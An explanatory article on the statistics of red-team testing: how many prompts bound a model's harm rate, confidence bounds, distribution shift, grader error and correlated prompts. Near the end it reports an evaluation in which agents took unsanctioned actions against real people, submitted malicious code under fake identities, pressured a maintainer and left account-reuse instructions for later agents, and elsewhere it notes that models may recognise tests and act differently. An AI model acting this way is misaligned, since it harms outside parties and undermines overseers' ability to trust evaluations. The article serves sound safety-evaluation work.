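# How many red-team prompts are needed to bound harm in deployment

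## What is being estimated when a model is tested on a finite set of prompts?

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it, usually before release, by sending it prompts and checking its responses. A prompt is the input the model receives, which can be a single question or a whole conversation up to the point where the model must reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual routine. A developer assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the responses for harmfulness, compares the scores with those of earlier versions or with a fixed threshold, and publishes the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

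Developers cite these results when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI uses a set of deliberately difficult prompts for its system cards and launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the model's rate of harmless replies to single prompts, which is slightly lower than its predecessor's, and announces the model's deployment with extra biological safeguards. Kaur adds that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical evidence. Late in 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a test becomes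 a condition of release, someone has to say how large it must be and what passing it establishes.

### Prompts as draws from a distribution

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed language models process billions a day. To draw conclusions about deployment from a test set, statisticians treat each prompt as a random draw. The deployment distribution, P, gives every possible prompt the probability that a real user sends it next. The evaluation distribution, Q, gives every possible prompt the probability that the developer's method produces it next. That method might be sampling from old logs or asking another model to write attacks. The n prompts the developer obtains form the empirical distribution, Q_n, in which each has weight 1/n.

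We fully observe only Q_n. For a hand-written test set, Q is itself somewhat fictional, because experts who write 500 prompts over two weeks are not drawing them independently from any distribution they could specify. Calculating a bound still requires a Q, so a bound based on their prompts applies to an imagined process that would keep producing prompts of the same sort.

Most language models also sample their replies, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and usable instructions on the next. Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to the same prompts and found that many prompts had a nonzero chance, below 1%, of producing the behaviour they were looking for. This was true even of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusal training) that the model refused on most attempts. The harm function h(x) is therefore the expected severity of the response to prompt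 x, averaged over all the replies the model might give. If severity can only be 0 or 1, h(x) is the probability of a harmful response to x, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability.

The measured harm rate depends on the severity scale and the rule for applying it, both of which someone has to choose. Kaur points out that a stricter judge who flags borderline replies will report a higher harm rate for the same model.

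### Rate, average and worst case

A model's harm in deployment can be defined in several ways. The harm rate, p, is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution P leads to a harmful response. Expected harm, E_P[h], is the average severity h over prompts drawn from P. Worst-case harm is the largest value of h over all the prompts that users might send. When severity is always 0 or 1, the harm rate and expected harm are equal. Otherwise they can differ greatly.

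Suppose models A and B each give a harmful response to 1 prompt in 1,000. All of A's harmful responses have severity 1, such as insults. So do 99 in 100 of B's, but the other has severity 10,000, such as working instructions for a poison. Over a million prompts, each model gives about 1,000 harmful responses. These total about 1,000 units of harm for A and 100,990 for B, of which 100,000 come from ten severe responses. B's expected harm is therefore about 101 times A's, even though their harm rates are the same. A test of 1,000 prompts would very probably miss the difference, because B gives a severe response only once in 100,000 prompts on average, so about 99 in 100 such tests would contain none.

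Measures of the tail fall between the average and the worst case. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loss on a single response from the risk, a summary of losses across the whole population. They argue that a good average can hide very bad outcomes for some users. One summary they bound is conditional value at risk, the mean loss among the worst-off fraction of cases. For the worst 1 in 100,000 responses, that mean is 1 for model A and 10,000 for model B.

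Risk also depends on how many prompts the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of N deployment prompts produces the harmful behaviour. When severity is 0 or 1, this equals 1 minus the product of (1 − h(x)) over all N prompts. A failure with a negligible chance on each prompt can therefore become almost certain when N is large.

The running example is a hypothetical assistant that handles 10 million conversations a month. Its developer will tolerate at most 100 harmful ones a month on average, which is a long-run harm rate of 1 in 100,000. For simplicity, each conversation counts as one prompt with one response. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the count would still exceed 100 in nearly half of all months by chance. If the harm were so grave that even one case was unacceptable, this tolerance would be far too loose.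 Keeping the chance of any occurrence in a month below 5% would require a rate under about 1 in 195 million.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is demanding by current standards, but not absurdly so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. The comparison is rough because that figure covers one category of harm, counts turns rather than conversations, and refers to what the model itself produces.

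### Three sources of error

The developer wants E_P[h] and has a test score. Let g be the harm function as the test measures it, with the developer's grader and under test conditions, and let S be the score, the average measured severity over the n test prompts. The gap then splits exactly into three terms:

E_P[h] − S = (E_Q[g] − S) + (E_P[g] − E_Q[g]) + (E_P[h] − E_P[g])

The brackets are, in order, sampling error (Q_n versus Q), distribution shift (Q versus P), and scoring or behavioural error (measured harm versus harm in use). The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity holds for any values.

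The terms can differ greatly in size, as in this invented example. A developer runs 1,000 hard prompts and scores 12 responses as harmful, so S is 1.2%. With unlimited prompts from the same source, the rate would be 1.0%. On real users' prompts, with the same grader and conditions, it would be 0.003%. In actual use, where a filter stops some harmful replies, it is 0.001%. Sampling error accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the gap between S and the rate in actual use, and distribution shift accounts for 0.997. Running a million prompts instead of a thousand would bring S close to 1.0%, which is still about a thousand times the rate in actual use.

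Sampling error is the part of the error that shrinks with more prompts. If the n prompts are drawn independently and the harm rate under Q is p, the score typically differs from p by about the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a rate of 1% and 1,000 prompts, that is roughly 0.3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. Sampling error also includes the randomness of the model's replies, since each new prompt brings a new reply. For rare failures, the usual problem is that the sample contains none. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of catching it is about 1 in 10, and it would occur about once a month with the assistant in the running example.

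Distribution shift stays the same size however many prompts the developer draws from the same Q. Kaur gives the extreme case. Suppose all the harm lies in some region of prompts that Q almost never reaches and that P reaches almost always. A clean result, meaning a test with no harmful response, is then nearly certain, and so is harm in deployment. Without some assumption that links Q to P, a clean result on Q places no upper limit on harm under P. (The Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, is one way of stating such a link.)

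Testing can also overstate the harm in deployment. OpenAI built the difficult prompts in the GPT-5.6 card around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." A model can fail often on such prompts but rarely in ordinary use. Hard prompts overstate the harm in situations that the developer thought of but may leave out others, so their failure rate is not always a safe overestimate.

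Scoring error arises when the grader mislabels responses. When harmful responses are rare, even a low rate of mislabelling can badly distort the measured rate of harm. If 1 response in 100,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000, false alarms outnumber real cases by about ten to one. A grader that misses half of all harmful responses halves the measured rate, at any sample size. The developer can reduce these errors by checking the grader against careful human judgement, but not by running the same grader on more prompts.

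Behavioural error arises when the model responds differently in the test from how it responds to users. This can happen partly because the surrounding system differs. OpenAI runs its difficult prompts without system-level safeguards, so the measured harm can exceed what reaches users. The model may also recognise the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as real traffic or evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. Much of this accuracy seems to have come from obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can spot a test doesn't necessarily behave better in one. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that measured harm is lower than harm in use, which evaluators could not detect from the test score alone.

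Williams and colleagues also offer a rare measurement of the relative size of these errors. They took conversations from an earlier model's real traffic, had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply, and compared the resulting rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Their worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that miss came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this study, behavioural error contributed more than distribution shift to the worst misses. But the prompts came from recent real use, which keeps the shift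 small by design, and there is little reason to expect the same ordering for a hand-written attack set.

### What "with confidence 1 − delta" means

Statistical guarantees about test results are usually confidence bounds. Here, the bound is an upper limit, computed from the sample, that has at most probability delta of falling below the true harm rate. A delta of 0.05 gives 95% confidence. The probability comes from the random draw of the test set, because the true rate is fixed and the limit varies with the prompts drawn. If many developers each drew a fresh test set and computed a limit this way, at most about 5% of them would get one below the true rate. Zollo and colleagues explain that the bound allows for error because a sample is sometimes unrepresentative by chance.

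In their example, an organisation wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's replies have a toxicity score under 0.05. The 92.5% is a share of replies, whereas the 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct answer, so raising the 95% would not make any reply less toxic.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. Zollo and colleagues' main methods require the test data to be independent draws from the distribution the model will face in deployment, so in the notation above, Q must equal P. If it doesn't, an unadjusted bound still holds for the measured harm rate under Q, but delta doesn't account for any difference between that rate and the actual harm rate in deployment. Delta also doesn't account for choosing a model by its test results. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest limit will be wrong with probability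 greater than delta. Zollo and colleagues' method chooses among candidate instructions for a chatbot, so they require the guarantee to hold for all the approved candidates at once.

Calculating the probability that a model is safe requires an estimate of how likely it was to be unsafe before the test. The test does not supply this, so 95% confidence cannot be read as a 95% probability that the model is safe. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and compares an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 to an acceptable one with half that rate. A clean result, meaning no harmful responses, is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, so it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.77. Someone who initially put the probability that the model is unsafe at 50% should lower it to 44%, and someone who started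 at 90% should lower it to 87%. Both can quote the same 95% confidence bound, a harm rate of at most 0.57%, which is well above both models' harm rates.

An advantage of the confidence bound is that a developer and a regulator can agree on it even if their priors differ. But the bound may be weak. For the assistant with 10 million conversations a month, a limit of 0.57% allows up to about 57,000 harmful conversations, against a tolerance of 100. Even that limit assumes that the test prompts were independent draws from real use and that the grader made no mistakes. When none of the n test prompts produces a harmful response, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

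## How many harmless answers does it take to bound the harm rate?

The rule of three follows from a few lines of algebra if the prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest and the grader correctly labels every response as harmful or harmless. The only remaining error is then sampling error, for which statisticians have exact formulas.

### A clean result

If a prompt leads to a harmful response with probability p, then n independent prompts all get harmless responses with probability (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% produces a clean result about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% about 0.25% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have probability exactly delta:

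(1 − p)^n = delta, so the upper limit is 1 − delta^(1/n)

The limit holds with confidence 1 − delta because, if the true rate is higher than the limit, the probability of a clean result is below delta. The developer would then report this too-low limit less than delta of the time.

For large n, the limit is close to −ln(delta)/n. When delta is 0.05, −ln(delta) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. This approximation is slightly higher than the exact limit, which makes it conservative, and the difference matters only in small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from 3/n.

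Solving for n instead gives the number of clean prompts needed for a chosen limit, ln(delta)/ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many prompts. The assistant in the running example, with its tolerance of 1 in 100,000, needs 299,572 clean prompts. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more prompts, because the constant rises from 3.0 to 4.6. A developer who tests twenty versions and releases the best can restore the 95% guarantee by computing each limit with delta/20, which raises the constant to 6.0.

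A model can easily fail such a test even if its harm rate is below the developer's limit. Suppose its true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit. It would answer all 299,572 prompts harmlessly only about 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

The limit is also a weak forecast of whether any harm will occur. After n clean prompts, it still allows up to a 1 − delta, or 95%, chance of at least one harmful response in the next n prompts, because the limit is defined as the rate at which n clean prompts have probability delta. Lowering that maximum to 5% takes about 58 times as many test prompts as deployment prompts. For the assistant's 10 million conversations a month, that is about 584 million test prompts.

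When a harmful task has several steps, the conversion from single attempts to many attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it fails every time. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 8.8% at every milestone. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the test results limit its chance of completing the task to 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a milestone in deployment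 than in the test, which the test results can't confirm.

### When some responses are harmful

The same reasoning works when the test finds k harmful responses. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer harmful responses would have probability delta:

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = delta

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n prompts led to harm. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which its two authors published in 1934. It has no simple formula when k is above zero, but statistical software computes it as the 1 − delta quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. These are the limits at 95% confidence:

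| Harmful responses | Upper limit with 3,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,510 |
| 10 | 0.56% | about 16,960 |

A test that finds one harmful response still bounds the harm rate, but the upper limit is a little over 50% higher than if there had been none. A developer who expects a few harmful responses can plan a larger test to allow for them.

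The developer must set that allowance before starting. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 prompts, sees one harmful response, runs about 1,750 more without another, and then reads the limit from the second row. Under this plan, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has two chances to pass. It has a 5% probability of passing on the first, and the second adds 2.6 percentage points, so the error rate is about 7.6%.

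Developers who check the results as they come in need a bound that holds whenever they stop, however the results affect that decision. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide one for a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. This suits a developer who fixes or plans for each known failure and worries about new ones. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was lower than a standard one that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

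Testers often report a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit. They calculate each limit with delta/2, so at 95% confidence the upper limit after n harmless answers and no harmful ones is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.61% with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. The 90 cases from Claude models included 3 failures. Although that rate is similar, at 3.33%, the interval is 0.69% to 9.43%, so the upper limit is more than ten times the lower one.

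The bound applies only to the population the trials came from. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to a filter that should catch malicious prompts. Here n is the number of malicious prompts and k is the number the filter missed, so the bound limits the share of attacks that get through. That share can be far larger than missed attacks' share of all traffic. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead draw many replies to one fixed prompt, which bounds h(x) for that prompt alone. In their example, a model gave no harmful replies at a low randomness setting and four at a higher one. When no sampled reply is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so sampling can't show that harm is possible. To avoid this, they search the model's possible replies and add up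 the probabilities of the harmful ones they find.

#### Approximate intervals

Many evaluations report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a method that relies on the central limit theorem. With no harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only a harm rate of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found problems in less extreme cases. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

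Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is also an approximation. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. Because the number of harms is always a whole number, the exact bound usually has more than its stated confidence. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) notes that some statisticians call it wasteful for this reason.

For rare harms, the exact limit's extra width is worth having. After 3,000 clean prompts, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.090%, slightly lower than the exact 0.100%. But a model with a true rate just above 0.090% produces a clean result 6.7% of the time, so the Wilson limit's error rate at that harm rate is higher than the intended 5%. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which tests average performance and includes few rates this low. A Bayesian limit that starts from the same even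 spread is almost identical to the exact one, at 0.100%. It lets the developer say that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, but only by assuming beforehand that a rate above 50% was as likely as one below it.

### Three bounds on 3,000 prompts

Machine-learning papers often use general inequalities that work for any score between 0 and 1. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give one-sided versions of two of them. Each holds with probability at least 1 − delta:

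Hoeffding: true mean ≤ sample mean + √(ln(1/delta)/(2n))

Empirical Bernstein: true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2V ln(2/delta)/n) + 7 ln(2/delta)/(3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the scores in the sample. With 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the limits differ widely:

| Method | Limit after no harms | Limit after 30 harms | Clean prompts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.10% | 1.35% | 2,995 |
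| Empirical Bernstein | 0.29% | 1.78% | about 8,600 |
| Hoeffding | 2.2% | 3.2% | about 1.5 million |

All three limits are valid, and they differ because the methods use different amounts of information. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the scores vary. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that it in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when half the responses are harmful. At a harm rate of 0.1% the variance is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. Hoeffding's margin is also proportional to 1/√n, so a limit ten times lower takes a hundred times as many prompts. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion prompts.

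The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance. If every answer is harmless, that variance is zero, so the square-root term disappears and the remaining term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The resulting limit is still about 2.9 times the exact one. Part of the gap comes from having ln(2/delta) in place of ln(1/delta), because some of the allowed error probability goes to estimating the variance. The rest comes from the constant 7/3, which results from simplifications that keep the formula neat.

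Because every score is 0 or 1, the number of harmful responses follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is p. Clopper-Pearson uses that distribution directly, without estimating or simplifying anything, so there is little reason to use another method for a count of harmful responses.

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the results, so a developer can calculate it before testing. The inequality is also competitive when harm is very common, as it may be on a set of attacks chosen for their success. Shekhar and Ramdas compare two-sided Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals for large samples and find that empirical Bernstein's is narrower when the standard deviation is below about 0.458. For harmful-or-harmless scores, that means a harm rate below about 30% or above 70%, and Hoeffding does better between those rates. When harm is rare, Hoeffding's 2.2% comes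 from the method and gives almost no information about the model.

### Graded scores

Many graders give partial scores, such as 0.1 for a mildly harmful reply and 1 for the worst. If the scale has a known maximum, the developer can divide by it so that all scores lie between 0 and 1, then bound expected harm on that scale.

The exact limit for a test with no harmful answers also applies to severity scores. No score exceeds 1, so an average severity of m requires a score above zero on at least a fraction m of prompts. The chance that all n scores are zero is therefore at most (1 − m)^n, and 3,000 zeros still give an upper limit of 0.10% on average severity.

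When some scores are above zero, the count alone no longer determines the bound. Suppose 30 of 3,000 replies score 0.1 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.1%. Treating all 30 as fully harmful gives a Clopper-Pearson limit of 1.35%, which is valid but doesn't account for how mild they were. Hoeffding gives 2.3%. Empirical Bernstein gives 0.44% because it uses the variance of the scores, which is small when the scores are small.

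A less familiar inequality gives an even tighter bound, about 0.31% here. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) that Hoeffding's original paper contained this inequality, which is tighter than the one named after him. It treats the scores as if they were all 0 or 1 with the same average, which is the most variable case.

Their own method uses an imaginary betting game to adapt to the scores. To test whether the true average could be m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will be lower than m. Each score x multiplies the money by 1 + b(m − x), where b is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing x. If the true average is m or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. The developer can therefore rule out every m for which the money reaches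 1/delta.

This game gives the exact limit for a clean result when the gambler always makes the largest bet that can't lead to debt, b = 1/(1 − m). Each zero then multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m), so after n zeros the gambler has (1 − m)^(−n), which reaches 1/delta exactly when (1 − m)^n falls to delta. But a single score of 1 would leave the gambler with nothing, so practical strategies bet less and give a slightly higher limit after a clean result.

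Recent work focuses on how to choose the bets. Shekhar and Ramdas proved that the betting interval is close to the narrowest any valid method can achieve. Voráček and Orabona adjust each bet to the number of observations left and the amount the gambler still needs. They show that this adjustment makes Hoeffding's interval narrower in some cases and never wider. For small tests with graded scores, a betting interval is probably the best choice, though it requires software instead of a formula. All of these methods need a known maximum score, because without one a single unseen score could be large enough to change the average.

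### How far a clean result should change an opinion

A clean result also changes the odds that the model is unsafe, multiplying them by 0.77 in the earlier example of 520 prompts. Kaur calls this multiplier the likelihood ratio. For an unsafe model with harm rate p and an acceptable one with rate rp, where r is below 1, it equals

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

A developer who wants the ratio to be no higher than some threshold t needs approximately

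n ≥ −ln(t)/(p(1 − r))

The threshold t depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is L times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe, after testing, are at most 1/L, so t is 1/L divided by the prior odds. With even prior odds and L = 100, t is 0.01.

Kaur calculated the number of clean prompts each standard requires, taking the acceptable rate as half the unsafe one (r = 0.5). The first row comes from the zero-event formula and the others from the likelihood ratio:

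| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of being unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a developer can run at most N prompts, the formula also gives the lowest harm rate for which a clean result can meet the threshold, about −ln(t)/(N(1 − r)). By her two theorems, a large enough test fits within that limit for rates above this value but not for rates below it. With N at 100,000, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

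The boundary depends on the choice of N. The assistant receives 10 million conversations a month, so 300,000 is 3% of its monthly traffic, and an automated grader could plausibly score all 300,000 replies. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, people would have to check about 30 false alarms, which is manageable. Missed harmful replies would be a worse problem. The choice of r matters less at the strict end. Comparing the unsafe model with a nearly harmless model, instead of a model half as harmful, only halves the number of prompts.

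Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one harmful response. The two results carry equal evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, when the unsafe rate is approximately ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which she calls the crossing rate. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.133%. At an unsafe rate of 0.01%, a single harmful response carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result. At 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response.

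That second comparison is less striking than it sounds. At a rate of 1%, an unsafe model would give about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one between two and three. One harmful response is therefore evidence that the model is acceptable, and a clean result is stronger evidence of the same thing. Kaur notes that a single harmful response switches from counting against the model to counting in its favor at twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful response that counts against the model only between 0.133% and about 0.267%, a fairly narrow range.

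### Telling two models apart

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes more data than bounding the rate of a single model, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is smaller than either. For two independent sets of n prompts, the standard approximation is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of finding an improvement when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts for each model, the figure Kaur reports. In a test of that size, the older model would give about 37 harmful responses and the newer one about 18. Bounding a single model's rate below 1% took 299 prompts with no harmful responses. For a fall from 1 in 100,000 to half that, the formula gives about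 3.7 million prompts per model.

Kaur applied this standard to eight published test suites, simulating 8,000 comparisons for each combination of sample size and harm rates. When the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. The chance was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, the two most widely cited suites of attacks. If the older model's harm rate was 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

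The suites do better at bounding a single rate. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound it at 1%. None is large enough to bound it at 0.1%, and a model with that rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59.4% of the time and on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. A developer could therefore use the same suite to show that a model's harm rate is probably below 1%, but not to show that the rate has halved.

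A large apparent difference in failure rates can still be inconclusive. In *PresenceBench*, one way of instructing the models led to 6 safety failures in 72 cases, and the plain version led to 1 in 72. The first rate was six times the second, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and an exact test gave a p-value of 0.116. *PresenceBench* rightly treats the result as a reason for further study. Running both models on the same prompts can help by removing some of the variation between prompts, but it can't make up for having only seven failures in total.

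Kaur acknowledges several limits to her analysis. The mathematics is elementary, and its central bound dates from 1983. She had to assume the harm rates because developers publish few usable estimates, and she considers the broad conclusions more reliable than the exact percentages. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so placing them on a single scale compares little more than their sizes. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, and more would be needed if they are correlated.

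In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Nobody outside the company can calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound without those two numbers, and reporting them would take very little effort.

### When harm is common

A small test can be informative when harm is frequent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

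The observed rate is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 14.6%. The lower limit shows that the behaviour was not extremely rare under these conditions. If none of the 122 runs had shown the behaviour, the one-sided upper limit would have been 2.4%.

The rate differs widely between models. Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact intervals are about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.07% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall 8.2% therefore depends heavily on how many runs each model had, and it isn't an estimate for any one model.

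The test conditions were also far from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The instructions did not forbid using the open internet or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The interval describes repeated runs of this evaluation, so extending it to public use would require an assumption about how the two are related.

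The interval is probably too narrow even for this evaluation. The exact calculation treats the 122 runs as independent, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misbehaviour in one run could therefore make misbehaviour in another more likely, in which case the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent trials would.

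## What counts as one independent prompt?

AISI's agents made one run depend on another by leaving messages that later agents read. Test prompts usually depend on one another because many of them share a template. Kaur notes that benchmarks tend to contain a modest number of templates and many paraphrases of each. A model that refuses one request for a phishing email will probably refuse nine rewordings of it. Those nine refusals add less information than refusals of nine unrelated prompts would, but the exact bounds count all ten refusals as independent.

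### Families of similar prompts

Suppose the n prompts come in independent families of m, and let rho be the correlation between the outcomes (harmful or harmless) of two prompts in the same family. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p). A family contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts, and each pair adds a covariance of rho p(1 − p), so the number of harmful responses in a family has variance

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) rho p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1) rho]

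Adding the n/m families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured harm rate:

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1) rho]

Statisticians call the bracketed term the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would measure the rate with the same precision. Every prompt counts as independent when rho is 0, but a whole family counts as one prompt when rho is 1.

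With families of 10 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,579 independent ones. With families of 25, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 and the equivalent number falls to about 882, so a correlation that is easy to overlook can reduce the effective sample size by more than two-thirds.

Kaur found that almost no developer reports rho for a red-team test, so the nearest measurements come from capability tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined MGSM, which poses each school mathematics problem in ten languages. Allowing for the shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a rho of about 0.28. A developer who translates one attack into ten languages may find a similar rho. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark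 of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average rho of 0.896. Its effective sample size is therefore about 130, a fortieth of the number of questions.

The correlation also depends on what the test counts as harmful. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) studies outcomes defined by whether a score passes a threshold. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent rows for a threshold at the median and 621 for a threshold at the 95th percentile. A developer therefore can't measure rho on mildly rude replies and assume it applies to dangerous ones. Correlation fell towards the extremes in that collection, but Noonan shows that it doesn't have to under other kinds of dependence.

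Unequal family sizes increase the design effect because large families contribute more pairs of correlated prompts. Noonan's formula replaces m with the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. If half the families have 1 prompt and half have 19, the average size is 10 but the weighted size is 18.1. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.7 instead of 1.9.

### From effective sample size to a bound

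Putting the effective sample size of 1,579 into the formula for a clean result gives a limit of 0.19%. Kaur calls this calculation a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes the variance of the number of harmful responses, but the bound depends on the probability that this number is zero. Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different probabilities of zero. The binomial distribution also requires a whole number of trials, and the effective sample size is rarely a whole number.

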